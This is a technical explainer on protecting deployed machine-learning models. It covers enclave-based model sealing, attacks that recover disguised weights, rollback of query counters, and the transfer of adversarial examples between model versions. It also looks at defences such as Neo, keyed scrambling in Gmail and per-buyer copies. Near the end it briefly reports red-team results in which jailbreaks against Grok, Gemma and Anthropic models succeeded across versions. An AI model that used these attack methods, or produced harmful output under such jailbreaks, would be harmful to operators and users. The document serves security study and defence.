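A trusted execution environment is a processor area whose contents the rest of the device can't read. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (Duy, Noh and colleagues, 2021) describes the two most common kinds. Intel's SGX lets a program create an "enclave" that even the operating system can't read. ARM's TrustZone, common in phones, divides the processor into a normal world and a secure world. The secure world has its own operating system, so a flaw in that system can expose the model.

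Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues (2018), in *MLCapsule*, designed a way to deliver a model to an enclave on a customer's computer:

1. The customer downloads the enclave's program and can inspect its code, but it doesn't yet contain the model's weights.
2. The enclave creates a pair of keys, a public one for encrypting messages and a private one for decrypting them. The processor signs a report that this exact program is running and produced this public key. This step is called attestation.
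3. The provider checks the signature, encrypts the weights with the public key and sends them. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The enclave encrypts the weights again with a key that only the same program on the same processor can recreate. The customer's computer can then store them on its ordinary disk.
5. For each query, the enclave loads the weights one layer at a time, decrypts them, computes the answer and returns only that.

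After step 4, the customer can use the model offline, and their data never leaves the computer.

Hanzlik and colleagues define model secrecy by comparing this system with a simulation. The simulation doesn't contain the weights. It gives the customer an encrypted zero in their place and gets its answers from a model on a server. The design keeps the model secret if, for every practical attacker,

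|P(attacker guesses "real" when it is real) − P(attacker guesses "real" when it is simulated)|

is negligible. If attackers can't tell the two apart, anything they can learn from the device they could also have learned by querying a server. The definition puts no limit on how much those answers reveal.

Hanzlik and colleagues proved that MLCapsule meets this definition if the encryption is secure and nobody can forge an attestation. The proof doesn't cover side channels, such as how long a computation takes or its pattern of memory use. It also assumes the hardware works as intended. In 2018, researchers published an attack called Foreshadow, which broke SGX badly enough that Hanzlik and colleagues advised against using the then-current generation in practice, though they built their prototype on it to measure the overhead.

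In the prototype, classifying an image with the VGG-16 network took 1,145 milliseconds, compared with 736 on the same processor without protection. The smaller MobileNet took 427 milliseconds instead of 197. An enclave could use only about 90 megabytes of memory. One large layer took about a second until the researchers decrypted its weights in small pieces, which cut the time to a tenth of a second.

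### Counting queries offline

The enclave can also limit how often the customer uses the model. The provider sets a quota during setup, and the enclave counts its answers and stops when it reaches the quota. For finer control, the provider can require its signature on a hash of each input. The provider then approves every query without seeing the customer's data, but the customer has to be online.

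The customer can roll back the offline counter, which the enclave keeps in an encrypted file on the customer's disk. They can't read or edit this file, but they can copy it, use up the quota and put the old copy back. SGX doesn't check whether a stored file is the latest one. Hanzlik and colleagues suggest adding a hardware counter or having several machines keep track of the current state.

A quota also does more to prevent copying than evasion. A customer limited to 1,000 queries couldn't come close to copying a large network, but could make about 50 attacks like the 20-query ones that fooled commercial image services.

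### Why large models are split

Enclaves on ordinary processors can't use the graphics processor (GPU), which does the heavy arithmetic for large models. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that running a whole language model inside an enclave can make it up to 50 times slower. Many designs therefore split the work. The GPU multiplies inputs by the model's weights, which is about two thirds of the computation, and does another quarter that doesn't involve the weights. The enclave does the rest, less than 8%.

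The device's owner can read everything on the GPU, so the enclave has to disguise the weights before sending them there. A layer's weights form a table, and each column works like the spam filter's w. Most of the designs that Wang and colleagues reviewed shuffle the columns, multiply each by a secret number, or both. The GPU computes with the disguised columns, and the enclave then puts the results back in order and rescales them, which takes far less work than doing the original multiplication itself.

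Neither change affects a column's direction, meaning the proportions between its numbers. Wang and colleagues' ArrowMatch attack uses this. It works on models that a company has made by training a public model further, because the extra training usually changes the directions only a little.

Suppose a public model has the columns (2, −1) and (1, 3), and a company's further training changes them to (2.1, −0.9) and (0.8, 3.1). The enclave halves the first column, doubles the second and swaps them. The attacker sees (1.6, 6.2) and (1.05, −0.45), and compares their directions with the public columns using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions:

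| Column on the GPU | Cosine with public (2, −1) | Cosine with public (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| (1.6, 6.2) | −0.21 | 0.998 |
| (1.05, −0.45) | 0.998 | −0.08 |

The attacker sees the swap in the table, then rescales each column to the length of its public match and gets (2.06, −0.88) and (0.79, 3.06), which are close to the company's secret weights. A few of the model's answers are enough to correct the remaining errors in length.

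Wang and colleagues tested ArrowMatch against five disguises, on models including BERT, GPT-2 and an image classifier. By their measure, its copies were 1.67 times as good as copies trained on answers alone. An attacker with the unprotected weights did 1.70 times as well as that same baseline, so the disguises gave almost no protection. A company that trained its model from scratch would be safe from this attack, because the attacker would have no public model to compare it with.

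### The search for a better disguise

Wang and colleagues also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which adds a different multiple of one secret column to every column before shuffling. This changes the columns' directions, but the enclave can still correct the GPU's results with little computation. A model protected this way ran almost three times as fast as a fully shielded one, and the defence stopped ArrowMatch almost completely.

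It lasted about a year, until August 2026, when Liu, Ouyang and colleagues pointed out in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* that every disguised column contains some of the same secret column. A standard statistical method can find and remove this shared part, after which the columns match the public ones again. Their attack correctly matched at least 99.92% of the columns without querying the model. The rebuilt classifiers agreed with the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs.

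Using more secret columns improves protection but requires more computation in the enclave. With 512 of them, the rebuilt version of one BERT classifier agreed with the original 48% of the time, about the same as guessing on its two-class task. The attack still matched nearly all the columns.

Wang and colleagues had also argued that undoing ArrowCloak was as hard as "learning with errors", a problem on which much modern cryptography relies. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues found that the argument was backwards. Wang and colleagues had rewritten ArrowCloak's equations to look like learning with errors, but to prove their claim they needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors.

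Other split designs fail because they save time by preparing secret random noise in advance and reusing it. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this reuse to recover the secrets of one layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama model in about six minutes. *SLIM*, which proposes another design, describes the existing ones as either slow or insecure.

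Another approach keeps the secret weights off the GPU, so they don't need to be disguised. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) separates public and private weights before training, so the company's training changes only the parts that will run in the enclave, and the GPU handles only weights that anyone could download. The paper reports the same protection as shielding the whole model, with less than a tenth of the overhead.

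A GPU with its own trusted execution environment would make splitting unnecessary. According to Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, mature versions exist mainly on recent NVIDIA server chips. A company that installs its model in a customer's data centre may have this option, but the developer of a phone app usually doesn't.

### What a perfect seal leaves open

The device's owner can query the model even if the seal is perfect. The label-only attacks described earlier therefore still work, and the operator can't see them. At the speed of MLCapsule's MobileNet, an attack with 15,000 queries would take less than two hours.

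Atrey, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *SODA*, studied how much an owner can learn from a few queries. They give the example of a banking app that uses a model to choose credit card offers. By trying different inputs, a customer could find out which offers exist and what to enter to get the best one. The researchers sent 100 random queries to models that recognise physical activities from phone sensors or handwritten digits, and counted how many of the possible answers appeared:

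| Model | Six activities | Ten digits |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 66% | 30% |
| Logistic regression | 100% | 100% |
| Neural network | 100% | 91% |

Hiding the model's workings made this slower but didn't prevent it. The researchers added 1,000 inputs that the app collected but the model ignored. An attacker who didn't know which inputs mattered had to vary them all, and needed about 18 seconds instead of 0.1 to extract all the answers they could from the neural network.

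They also found that tiny random changes to an input almost never changed the model's answer, and presented this as a way to exploit the model. This is weak evidence of a threat, since any sensible classifier gives the same answer to nearly identical inputs.

Their defence runs a detector alongside the model on the device. The detector checks whether the inputs look unlike the training data, whether successive queries are unusually similar or different, and whether the answers are unusually varied or repetitive. It averages the three measures and flags the user if the result differs by more than 20% from what normal use would produce.

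After 50 queries, the detector classified 85% to 89% of users correctly on the activity data and 92% to 95% on the digits. However, false alarms were a serious problem on the activity data. The percentages imply that there were 100 attackers and 30 ordinary users, and that the detector wrongly flagged 9 or 10 of the 30. On the digits, it raised no false alarms but missed 14% to 22% of the attackers. The researchers tested only simple attacks, not groups of attackers who split their queries across devices.

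The detector roughly doubled the neural network's response time on a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer, to 0.29 seconds. It also needs a record of past queries, which the device's owner might delete or replace with an older copy. Atrey and colleagues encrypt the record, regularly back it up to a server and block the app if files disappear. Like MLCapsule's counter, the detector works offline only as long as the owner can't restore an earlier version of its record.

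### Updating a sealed model

To update a model in an enclave, the provider can largely repeat MLCapsule's setup. Encryption keeps the new weights secret in transit, but it doesn't show who sent them, because anyone can encrypt a message with a public key. The provider therefore needs to sign each model version, and the enclave has to check the signature. Otherwise, a fraudster could install their own model, such as a face-verification model that accepts everyone.

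A signature doesn't prevent rollback, which means restoring an older version of the model. The provider signed that version too, so its signature is still valid. A fraudster who has learned to fool version 6 of a loan app's face check can restore the old files when version 7 arrives and keep using the same trick. Rollback is mainly a danger when the attacker owns the device, since a spammer can't easily restore an old filter on someone else's laptop.

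The usual remedy is a version number inside the signed package and a hardware counter that can only go up. After installing version 7, the enclave sets the counter to 7 and rejects any lower version. The counter can't be stored in a file the owner can copy, because restoring the old files would also restore the old count.

An owner can also keep version 6 by refusing the update. An offline enclave cannot detect that a newer version exists. A provider could use a quota like MLCapsule's to make owners update, granting more queries only to devices that have installed the latest version. The old version would then work only until its quota ran out, but customers would have to connect regularly. A bank has an easier solution, because the loan application has to reach its server anyway. The server can require an attestation that the current version performed the face check.

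Each version should also have a new encryption key, so that a leaked key exposes only one version. New keys don't help if the attacker has broken the enclave or can forge its attestations, because the provider would then send the attacker every new version. The provider would have to stop trusting that processor until its manufacturer fixed the flaw, and might have to cut off honest customers with the same hardware. In a split design, a leaked version could also help an attacker uncover the next one. If the provider trained the new version from the old one, the attacker could use the old weights in place of the public model in ArrowMatch.

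A model wired into silicon has only one version, so it needs no signed updates or rollback protection. The operator may still be able to respond to an attack without replacing the chip, by changing the software around it. For example, lowering a spam filter's blocking threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 would stop the spammer's altered message, which scored 0.43. It would also block any legitimate mail that scores between 0.4 and 0.5, and the spammer could get through again by moving each measurement by 0.64 instead of 0.6.

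## Does replacing the model stop attacks already built against it?

When an operator replaces a model, many of the adversarial examples that attackers made for the old model will also fool the new one, because a model retrained for the same task on the same data tends to make the same mistakes.

In the running example, the spammer got past the first filter by changing the message (1, 0.5) to (0.4, 1.1). The table shows w·x + b for both messages under that filter and two possible replacements. A filter blocks a message when this value is positive.

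| Filter | Original message (1, 0.5) | Altered message (0.4, 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| First version: w = (2, −1), b = 0 | 1.5, blocks | −0.3, passes |
| Replacement A: w = (1, −2), b = 0.6 | 0.6, blocks | −1.2, passes |
| Replacement B: w = (2, 1), b = −1 | 1.5, blocks | 0.9, blocks |

Replacement A has quite different weights, but the altered message gets through by a wider margin than before. Replacement B blocks the altered message, but its second weight is positive, so it treats personal wording as a sign of spam. The harmless message (0, 1) lands exactly on its boundary, and it would block anything more personal. The spammer can also get a new message, (0.4, 0), past Replacement B, though the original model would have blocked it. An update stops old attacks only if it changes which inputs the model gets wrong, and the operator has to do this without adding new mistakes.

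### How many old attacks survive

Gmail uses a classifier called Magika to identify the type of each attachment and send it to the right malware scanner. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) found that Gmail was running the same weights Google had published. With those weights, an attacker could make Magika misidentify a file about 90% of the time by changing 10 bytes. When the researchers retrained the model from a different random start, examples made on one version fooled another only 35% of the time.

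Retraining therefore stopped most of the old attacks, but an attacker can also retrain the model from several random starts and look for input changes that fool all the resulting models. As Nasr and colleagues trained more of these substitutes, the attack's success rate rose back towards that of an attacker with the real weights.

Image classifiers did worse in *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022). On average, 86.6% of attacks built on stolen versions of a classifier also fooled the next version, even though the researchers had trained the versions to differ. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the rate depends on how much of the input an attacker can change.

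The evidence for language models conflicts. *REPRO* (2026) reported that attacks found on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with little change, but did not measure how often. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found that harmful attacks succeeded 12.3% to 33.7% of the time on the generation of Google's Gemma they were made for, but only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time on other generations. For image generators, *DIA* (2025) altered photographs so that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could not edit them properly, and the alterations kept part of their effect on versions 2.0 and 2.1.

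Hardening the old model may even help the attacker. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared models of 36 architectures and found that adversarial examples made on models trained to resist attack transferred better to other models than those made on ordinary models. This suggests that a stolen hardened model could be useful for building attacks on its successor, though the paper did not test successive versions of one product.

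### Recognising attacks made on a stolen version

Shan and colleagues accept that many attacks will transfer, and try to catch them as they arrive. Their system, Neo, is for an operator whose server has been broken into. The thief has the weights of the current version and of any stolen earlier. The next version has to resist attacks built on any combination of them. Neo works like this:

1. For each class, the operator generates a group of images that have nothing to do with the task and adds them to that class's training data. A classifier of animals and vehicles might learn to call stop signs "cats", for example. Each version gets different hidden images.
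2. The operator trains each version from scratch on the combined data. The versions agree on ordinary pictures but differ elsewhere, in ways the thief can't predict. The hidden images and the training data stay on a separate offline machine.
3. After a leak, the operator puts the next version into service and keeps the leaked versions beside it as a filter.
4. For each input, the new version chooses a label y. The filter then computes

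Δ = the largest value, over all leaked versions, of ℓ(new version) − ℓ(leaked version),

where ℓ is the loss, −ln(the probability that the version gives to y).

5. If Δ is above a threshold, the system rejects the input. The operator sets the threshold on ordinary inputs, so that it wrongly rejects a chosen share of them, such as 5%.

The filter works because an attacker usually alters an example until the stolen model gives the wrong answer a probability near 100%. Suppose a stolen version gives an altered cat image a 99.9% chance of being a dog, and the new version also answers "dog" but gives it only a 40% chance. The losses are 0.001 and 0.916, so Δ is about 0.92. For a real dog, the two versions might give 98% and 95%, which makes Δ only 0.03.

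Our spammer's message would also get past replacement A, which gives it a 77% chance of being legitimate, up from 57% under the first version. The loss is lower on the new version, so Δ is negative. The message barely fooled the old filter and happens to fool the new one by a wider margin. Such luck is common with two inputs, but with thousands of inputs an attacker who stops early usually fails to fool the new version.

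Shan and colleagues also prove a result for a simple case, in which the two versions are linear classifiers with the same slopes and outputs that differ by a constant D. They use the squared error as the loss. If the attack's loss on the stolen version is below γ and the attack transfers, its loss on the new version must be higher by more than

D(D − 2√γ).

This is positive only when D is more than 2√γ, so the versions must differ enough, or the attacker must have pushed the loss on the stolen version low enough. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, where the evidence is experimental.

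### How many leaks Neo survived

After one leak, the filter caught at least 99.3% of attacks on each of the four image tasks while wrongly rejecting 5% of ordinary inputs. The hidden images lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

An attacker who has stolen more versions can look for changes that fool all of them, which makes the filter less effective. On CIFAR-10, the typical Δ of an attack fell from 1.62 after one leak to 0.60 after seven, and the filter's catch rate fell to 81%. The table shows the average number of leaks before more than 20% of attacks succeeded against Neo. PGD repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. CW and EAD are also designed to keep the total change small.

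| Task | PGD | CW | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 objects | 7.1 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Seven types of skin cancer | 7.5 | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| Faces of 1,283 people | 7.9 | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| ImageNet | 7.5 | 9.6 | 9.7 |

Shan and colleagues adapted four alternatives for comparison, most of which involved training a group of models to have different weaknesses. Each lasted fewer than two leaks on average.

Both limits in the test favor the defender. At a 20% success rate, an attacker who makes five attempts should expect to succeed once. Rejecting 5% of ordinary inputs would be intolerable for a mail filter. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, Neo still withstood about four leaks when attacked with PGD.

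They also tried seven attacks designed to beat Neo, assuming the attackers knew the method and had the image generator and a tenth of the training data. The most damaging attack tried to make the stolen models forget their hidden images and learn new ones. It cut the number of leaks Neo survived on CIFAR-10 from 7.1 to 5.4. Another attack used examples made to be slightly less convincing to the stolen models. At most 36% of these fooled the new version, but 37% of those that did got past the filter. The researchers expect that others could design stronger attacks.

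All these attackers wanted a particular wrong label, so the figures may overstate the protection against attackers who accept any error. Neo also relies on other defences to stop attackers from querying the new version. That assumption is less safe than it was in 2022, because a label-only attack can now succeed in about 20 queries. An attacker could also use a few queries to repair an old example that no longer works.

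The filter also slows classification because it runs every input through every leaked version. After seven leaks, classifying a CIFAR-10 picture took 35 milliseconds instead of 5. The leaked versions sit on the same server, so a new attacker who breaks in gets all of them at once.

### Choosing versions that make different mistakes

Neo picks its hidden images at random. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024), describes how to choose them so that fewer attacks transfer in the first place.

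They begin with a problem small enough to solve exactly. A support vector machine separates two groups of points in a plane with a straight line, placed halfway across the narrowest gap between them. Adding a single hidden point to one group changes where the gap is and so tilts or moves the line. Call A₁ the region where version 1 mistakes negative inputs for positive ones, and A₂ the same region for version 2. The paper measures transfer from version 1 to version 2 as

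area(A₁ ∩ A₂) / area(A₁),

which is the share of version 1's errors that version 2 repeats. Ding and colleagues prove that transfer is zero if the two lines slope in opposite directions and cross inside the positive class's territory. One version then makes its mistakes at the top of the plane and the other at the bottom. Two hidden points chosen at random have an even chance of tilting the lines the same way, which leaves a large overlap.

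A third version can't avoid both regions completely. The proof alternates between the two slopes and shifts the lines to keep the overlap small. In the paper's numerical example with four versions, an attacker who has all the earlier ones gets a transfer rate of at most 0.17. The formula in the paper's appendix gives a limit of 0.32 for six versions and 0.37 for eight, though a table in the main text gives slightly higher figures for both. The limit never exceeds 0.5 in this construction, because in a very long sequence the third version almost coincides with the first and repeats all of the first's errors but none of the second's.

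These limits treat every point in the regions as equally likely. But the third version's region lies entirely inside the first version's, so an attacker who goes further than necessary past the first version's boundary would do better than the limits suggest.

For deep networks, the researchers turn this into a search:

1. They train an ordinary model and look at its features, the numbers it computes just before choosing a class.
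2. They take feature values from the edge of a class and move them further out, to places where no real data lies.
3. They alter generated images until the ordinary model gives them these feature values, and add them to the training data of the class they want to protect.
4. They train 50 candidate versions, each with its own hidden images.
5. After each leak, they attack the remaining candidates using all the leaked versions, and deploy the candidate that resists best.

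The operator can do the training in advance, so a replacement is ready when a leak occurs.

The researchers built sequences of eight versions. An attacker who had one version fooled another in the same sequence 19% of the time on average on CIFAR-10, 13% on skin cancer and 2% on faces. On CIFAR-10, the sequence resisted combined attacks better than models retrained from new starting weights or with the data in a new order, and better than models made with Neo's random hidden images. Accuracy fell by less than one point on CIFAR-10 and faces, and rose slightly on skin cancer.

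The protection was much weaker against repeated theft. An attacker with all seven earlier versions fooled the eighth CIFAR-10 version 75.2% of the time. Adding Neo's filter cut this to 22.5%, just above the cutoff Neo's designers used for counting a model as recovered. Choosing the hidden images well is therefore most useful after the first leak, and the filter provides more of the protection after later ones.

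Training 50 candidates also takes a lot of computation, and Ding and colleagues couldn't test the method on ImageNet. It still took less computation than TRS, an existing method that trains a fixed group of dissimilar models together. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training data took 29 minutes for all 50 candidates, compared with more than 100 minutes for eight models with TRS.

### A secret key in Gmail

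Nasr and colleagues worked on a related problem. Google wanted to keep Magika public but needed a private version for Gmail that attacks on the public one would not fool. The researchers tried changing the architecture, changing which parts of a file the model reads, and training the two models to have dissimilar gradients. Each change made attacks built on a single substitute model less likely to fool the private one, but none stopped an attacker who knew the method and trained many substitutes.

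Scrambling the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them worked better. The scrambling uses one round of AES, a standard cipher that normally uses ten or more. More rounds made the model noticeably less accurate, because they hide the patterns it needs. Even an attacker who trained 512 substitute models with other keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling added less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed the defence in Gmail.

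The attacker's substitutes had different keys from the target, so the experiment also suggests that a new key would make a good update after a leak. Nasr and colleagues didn't test new keys as updates, and the operator would have to retrain the model to match the new key. They warn that an attacker who gets the weights and key, or who can send enough queries to the private model, could still succeed. They also doubt that the method would work for tasks with subtler patterns than those in file types.

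### Models that change while in use

Between updates, a deployed model usually stays exactly the same, so it repeats any mistake for as long as it's in service. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, describes a very simple way to exploit this. The attacker sends ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong, then sends that input again and again. If the model's ordinary error rate is r, this takes about 1/r attempts. Over m inputs, the error rate under attack is

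(m − 1/r) / m.

A CIFAR-10 classifier that is wrong 2% of the time makes its first mistake after about 50 inputs. If an attacker can send 10,000 inputs, the error rate under attack is about 99.5%. To keep that rate to 5%, the model would need an ordinary error rate of about 1 in 10,000. For any ordinary error rate above zero, the error rate under attack approaches 100% the longer the model stays in use.

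Training a model to resist small alterations doesn't help here, since the attacker hasn't altered anything. Randomizing the model's answers helps only a little, because if the model usually gets some input wrong, the attacker can find that input and submit it again.

The formula also shows how often the operator would have to update the model. Suppose an attacker needs 20 queries to find a working example, as in the strongest recent attack on commercial image services, and has to start again after every update. If the operator replaces the model after every 10,000 of the attacker's queries, 99.8% of those queries succeed. Replacing it after every 100 queries lowers this to 80%, and replacing it after every 40 lowers it to 50%. No operator retrains that often, and the attacker's success rate would be even higher if old examples still worked on the new model.

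Goodfellow therefore argues for models that change continually while in use. The paper's example is a classifier that remembers every input and refuses to classify the same one twice. The attacker then has to find a new mistake each time, which brings the error rate back to r or below. Goodfellow presents this only as a demonstration. The classifier would refuse the second copy of a legitimate email sent to two people, and an attacker could evade it by changing the input slightly. An attacker with the weights could also collect thousands of different mistakes offline and use each one once.

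Goodfellow hopes for a model that changes so unpredictably that an attacker who once knew everything about it soon knows very little. The paper doesn't say how to build one, and it acknowledges a serious obstacle. Further training can ruin a model, and nobody can check in advance that updates will stay reliable indefinitely.

How much replay matters depends on the setting. Goodfellow contrasts face recognition at a guarded entrance with a detector of fake images. An attacker who keeps returning to the entrance in different patterned glasses risks arrest. With fake images, the attacker can test uploads from anonymous accounts and needs only one that the detector accepts, because that image can then spread everywhere. Spam is closer to the fake-image case.

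### A different copy for each user

An attack built on one device can also be replayed on others that run the same model. If every car of one make runs the same model, an attacker can test altered road signs on their own car, then put up one that works where other people's cars will pass. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proposes giving each buyer a different version of the model, so that an input that fools one version is unlikely to fool another.

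Training every copy separately would be too expensive for a product with thousands of buyers. Instead, the seller trains one model M and adds a component R that depends on a secret number for each buyer:

scores for buyer i = M(x) + R_i(x), rescaled to add up to 1.

In the version the researchers call an attractor, R creates many small, steep bumps and holes in the scores. An attack that follows the slope falls into the nearest hole, and the holes are in different places in each copy. Another version mixes each class's score with the score of a randomly chosen partner class. Ten classes allow about 3.6 million pairings. A spam filter with two classes would allow only two pairings, unless the seller added dummy classes.

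On a set of German traffic signs, examples that the HopSkipJump attack found on one copy fooled another 0.5% of the time, compared with 6.5% when the copies were trained separately. Accuracy fell from 95.8% to between 95.1% and 95.3% on the traffic signs, and by about two points on CIFAR-10.

Even the 6.5% is far below the transfer rates for Gmail's classifier and Neo's versions. The choice of attack probably explains much of this. HopSkipJump's examples sit just past the decision boundary of one copy, so they can easily fail to cross another's. A buyer who made larger changes might get more examples to transfer.

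Buyers can also pool their copies. Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023), in *Adaptive Attractors*, found that the success rate of attacks on the original scheme rose steadily with each extra copy. Attackers who look for a change that works on several copies are less likely to fall into holes that only one copy has. The researchers then varied the strength of the added component according to how close an input is to the decision boundary, which in effect moves the holes as the attack proceeds. With this defence, the success rate levelled off at about 15% however many copies the attackers combined.

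These schemes depend on buyers seeing only the model's labels, whether it runs on a remote service or in protected hardware. A buyer who extracted the weights could probably separate the added component from the shared model M and then attack M directly. The resulting examples would have a good chance of working on every copy.

### Who notices the leak?

The schemes make different assumptions about what the attacker has and what the operator knows.

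| Scheme | What the attacker has | Does the operator need to detect a leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Neo | Weights of earlier versions | Yes |
| Chosen versions (Ding and colleagues) | Weights of earlier versions | Yes |
| Secret key in Gmail | The public model and the method | Only if the key or private weights leak |
| Models that change in use | Answers to queries | No |
| Different copies | Their own sealed copy | No, but the seal must hold |

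Shan et al. and Ding et al. expect operators to learn of a theft from intrusion alarms, server logs or attacks that start succeeding. This is reasonable for a well-monitored server, though successful attacks reveal the theft only after the damage has begun. It is much less reasonable for a phone, because someone who copies a model from their own phone's memory sets off no alarm on the operator's servers.

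An operator who can't detect leaks could assume that every version leaks and replace the model on a schedule. But Neo survives only about seven to eleven leaks, so monthly updates would exhaust its protection within a year. Slower updates would make the protection last longer but give a thief more time with the current version.

There appears to be no published attempt from 2025 or 2026 to break Neo or the 2024 versioning method, so the evidence for them comes mainly from their designers' own experiments. Outside tests would help to settle how far operators can rely on these methods, since stronger attacks have defeated many earlier defences, as Shan and colleagues note. The Gmail work is the most relevant recent evidence. It shows that ordinary retraining fails against a determined attacker, but that a better-designed change can hold up for at least one task.

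Neo and the 2024 method would not have saved Chrome's phishing filter, because they protect a new version only while its weights are secret.

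## What can an update break or give away, and what slows it down?

An update that corrects some of a model's mistakes usually adds new ones. Suppose an operator tests its spam filter on ten spam messages, of which the current version catches six. It has two retrained versions to choose from, and each catches seven:

| | Both old and new catch | Only the old one catches | Only the new one catches | New total |
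|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update A | 5 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Update B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The messages that only the old filter catches are negative flips, inputs that the old version classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. Updates A and B have the same accuracy, but A lets through one message that the old filter stopped, while B lets through three.

An attacker can exploit negative flips without devising a new attack. *MADAR* (2025), a paper on malware detection, describes a "retrograde malware attack", in which attackers re-release old malware once an updated detector no longer recognizes it.

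*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) measured how much malware detectors forget when they learn only from each new batch of apps. In most of the experiments, detectors caught about 3% of the malware in the test data before an update but missed it afterwards. For one type of detector, the figure was 6.4%. Retraining on all the apps collected so far would be safer, but the collection grows quickly, as the AV-TEST Institute records about 450,000 new malware samples a day.

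The researchers then penalised the new version for changing its output on samples that the old version had classified correctly. The table compares the results of one training method with those of full retraining on two collections of apps.

| Training | Negative flips, ELSA | Malware caught, ELSA | Negative flips, TESSERACT | Malware caught, TESSERACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New batches only | 3.4% | 83.9% | 2.9% | 85.0% |
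| New batches, with penalty | 1.2% | 83.1% | 1.8% | 81.2% |
| All past data | 1.2% | 87.1% | 0.5% | 92.3% |

On TESSERACT, the penalty prevented some negative flips but made the detector miss more malware overall. This does more harm than good unless attackers are especially likely to reuse old samples. Full retraining did at least as well on every measure, so the penalty is mainly useful to operators who can't fully retrain.

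Updates that add new classes carry the most risk, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). The new classes can reduce the margins of the old ones, so a slight shift in the decision boundary can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

### More robust on average, but not for every input

The same thing can happen to a model's resistance to attack. In the running example, suppose the spammer can change each measurement by at most 0.3. The absolute values of the weights add up to 3 in both the first filter and Replacement A, so the spammer's best change lowers w·x + b by 0.9 on either filter. The table shows w·x + b before and after the change for three spam messages.

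| Message | First version | Replacement A |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 1.5 → 0.6, blocks | 0.6 → −0.3, passes |
| (0.4, 0) | 0.8 → −0.1, passes | 1.0 → 0.1, blocks |
| (0.35, 0) | 0.7 → −0.2, passes | 0.95 → 0.05, blocks |

Replacement A withstands attacks on two of the three messages, while the first version withstands attacks on only one, so the update makes the filter more robust on average. But the spammer can now disguise the first message, which was impossible before. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, call this a robustness negative flip, meaning that the old model resists every change within the budget but at least one such change fools the new model.

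They looked for these flips in seven published CIFAR-10 classifiers, all trained to resist attack. They attacked each model separately on 2,000 test images, changing each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Even when a more robust model replaced a less robust one, about 2% to 6% of the images were robustness negative flips.

Their remedy, robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT), starts from the more robust model that the operator wants to switch to and trains it further. For each training image x with label y, it looks for the altered image x′ within the budget that makes the following sum as large as possible, then adjusts the model f to make the sum smaller:

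γ · L(y, f(x′)) + α · D(f(x′), f_source(x′)) + β · [old model is right on x′] · D(f(x′), f_old(x′)).

L measures how wrong the model's answer is, and D is half the squared distance between two models' raw class scores. The first term trains f to give the right answer. The second keeps its scores close to those of the robust model it started from. The third keeps its scores close to the old model's, but only where the old model classifies the altered image correctly, because the bracket equals 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The weights α, β and γ add up to 1.

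Angioni and colleagues tested RCAT on ten updates that improved both accuracy and robustness, choosing the ones with the most robustness negative flips. They compared it with PCT, an earlier method that penalises only ordinary negative flips, and with PCAT, a version of PCT that trains on adversarial examples. The table shows the average change in percentage points compared with simply installing the new model. Negative numbers are improvements.

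| Method | Errors on unaltered images | Negative flips | Errors under attack | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCT | −4.6 | −1.6 | +15.1 | +11.0 |
| PCAT | −2.6 | −1.1 | +4.4 | +2.2 |
| RCAT | −1.6 | −1.0 | +0.3 | −0.2 |

PCT made the models look better on normal images but much easier to attack, so an operator who checked only ordinary accuracy could miss the second effect.

RCAT avoided this damage, but it reduced robustness negative flips only from 4.9% to 4.7% of images, a drop of about four images in 2,000, and they rose in three of the ten updates. It was more effective against ordinary negative flips, which it cut by about a third, from 2.9% to 1.9%, with almost no loss of robustness. The researchers haven't yet tested it on spam or malware, where attackers can make much larger changes.

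Language models can also become easier to attack from one version to the next. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) obtained 620 confirmed harmful responses from Anthropic's Fable 5 and 1,282 from its successor, Fable 5.1, although it tried only half as many attack families on the newer model. It concludes that operators should test each version separately for each type of harm. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* found that attacks succeeded more often on Gemma 3 than on Gemma 2, then less often on Gemma 4. With only three runs per model, this pattern is suggestive at best.

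### What two versions reveal together

An update can also reveal what the operator trained the new version on. Suppose the operator of the two-weight filter finds the spammer's altered message, (0.4, 1.1), and trains the filter on it for one step. For this kind of model, a training step is

w ← w + η(y − s)x and b ← b + η(y − s),

where y is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail, s is the current score, and η sets the size of the step. The message scored 0.43. With η = 1, the weights change from (2, −1) to (2.23, −0.37), and b changes from 0 to 0.57.

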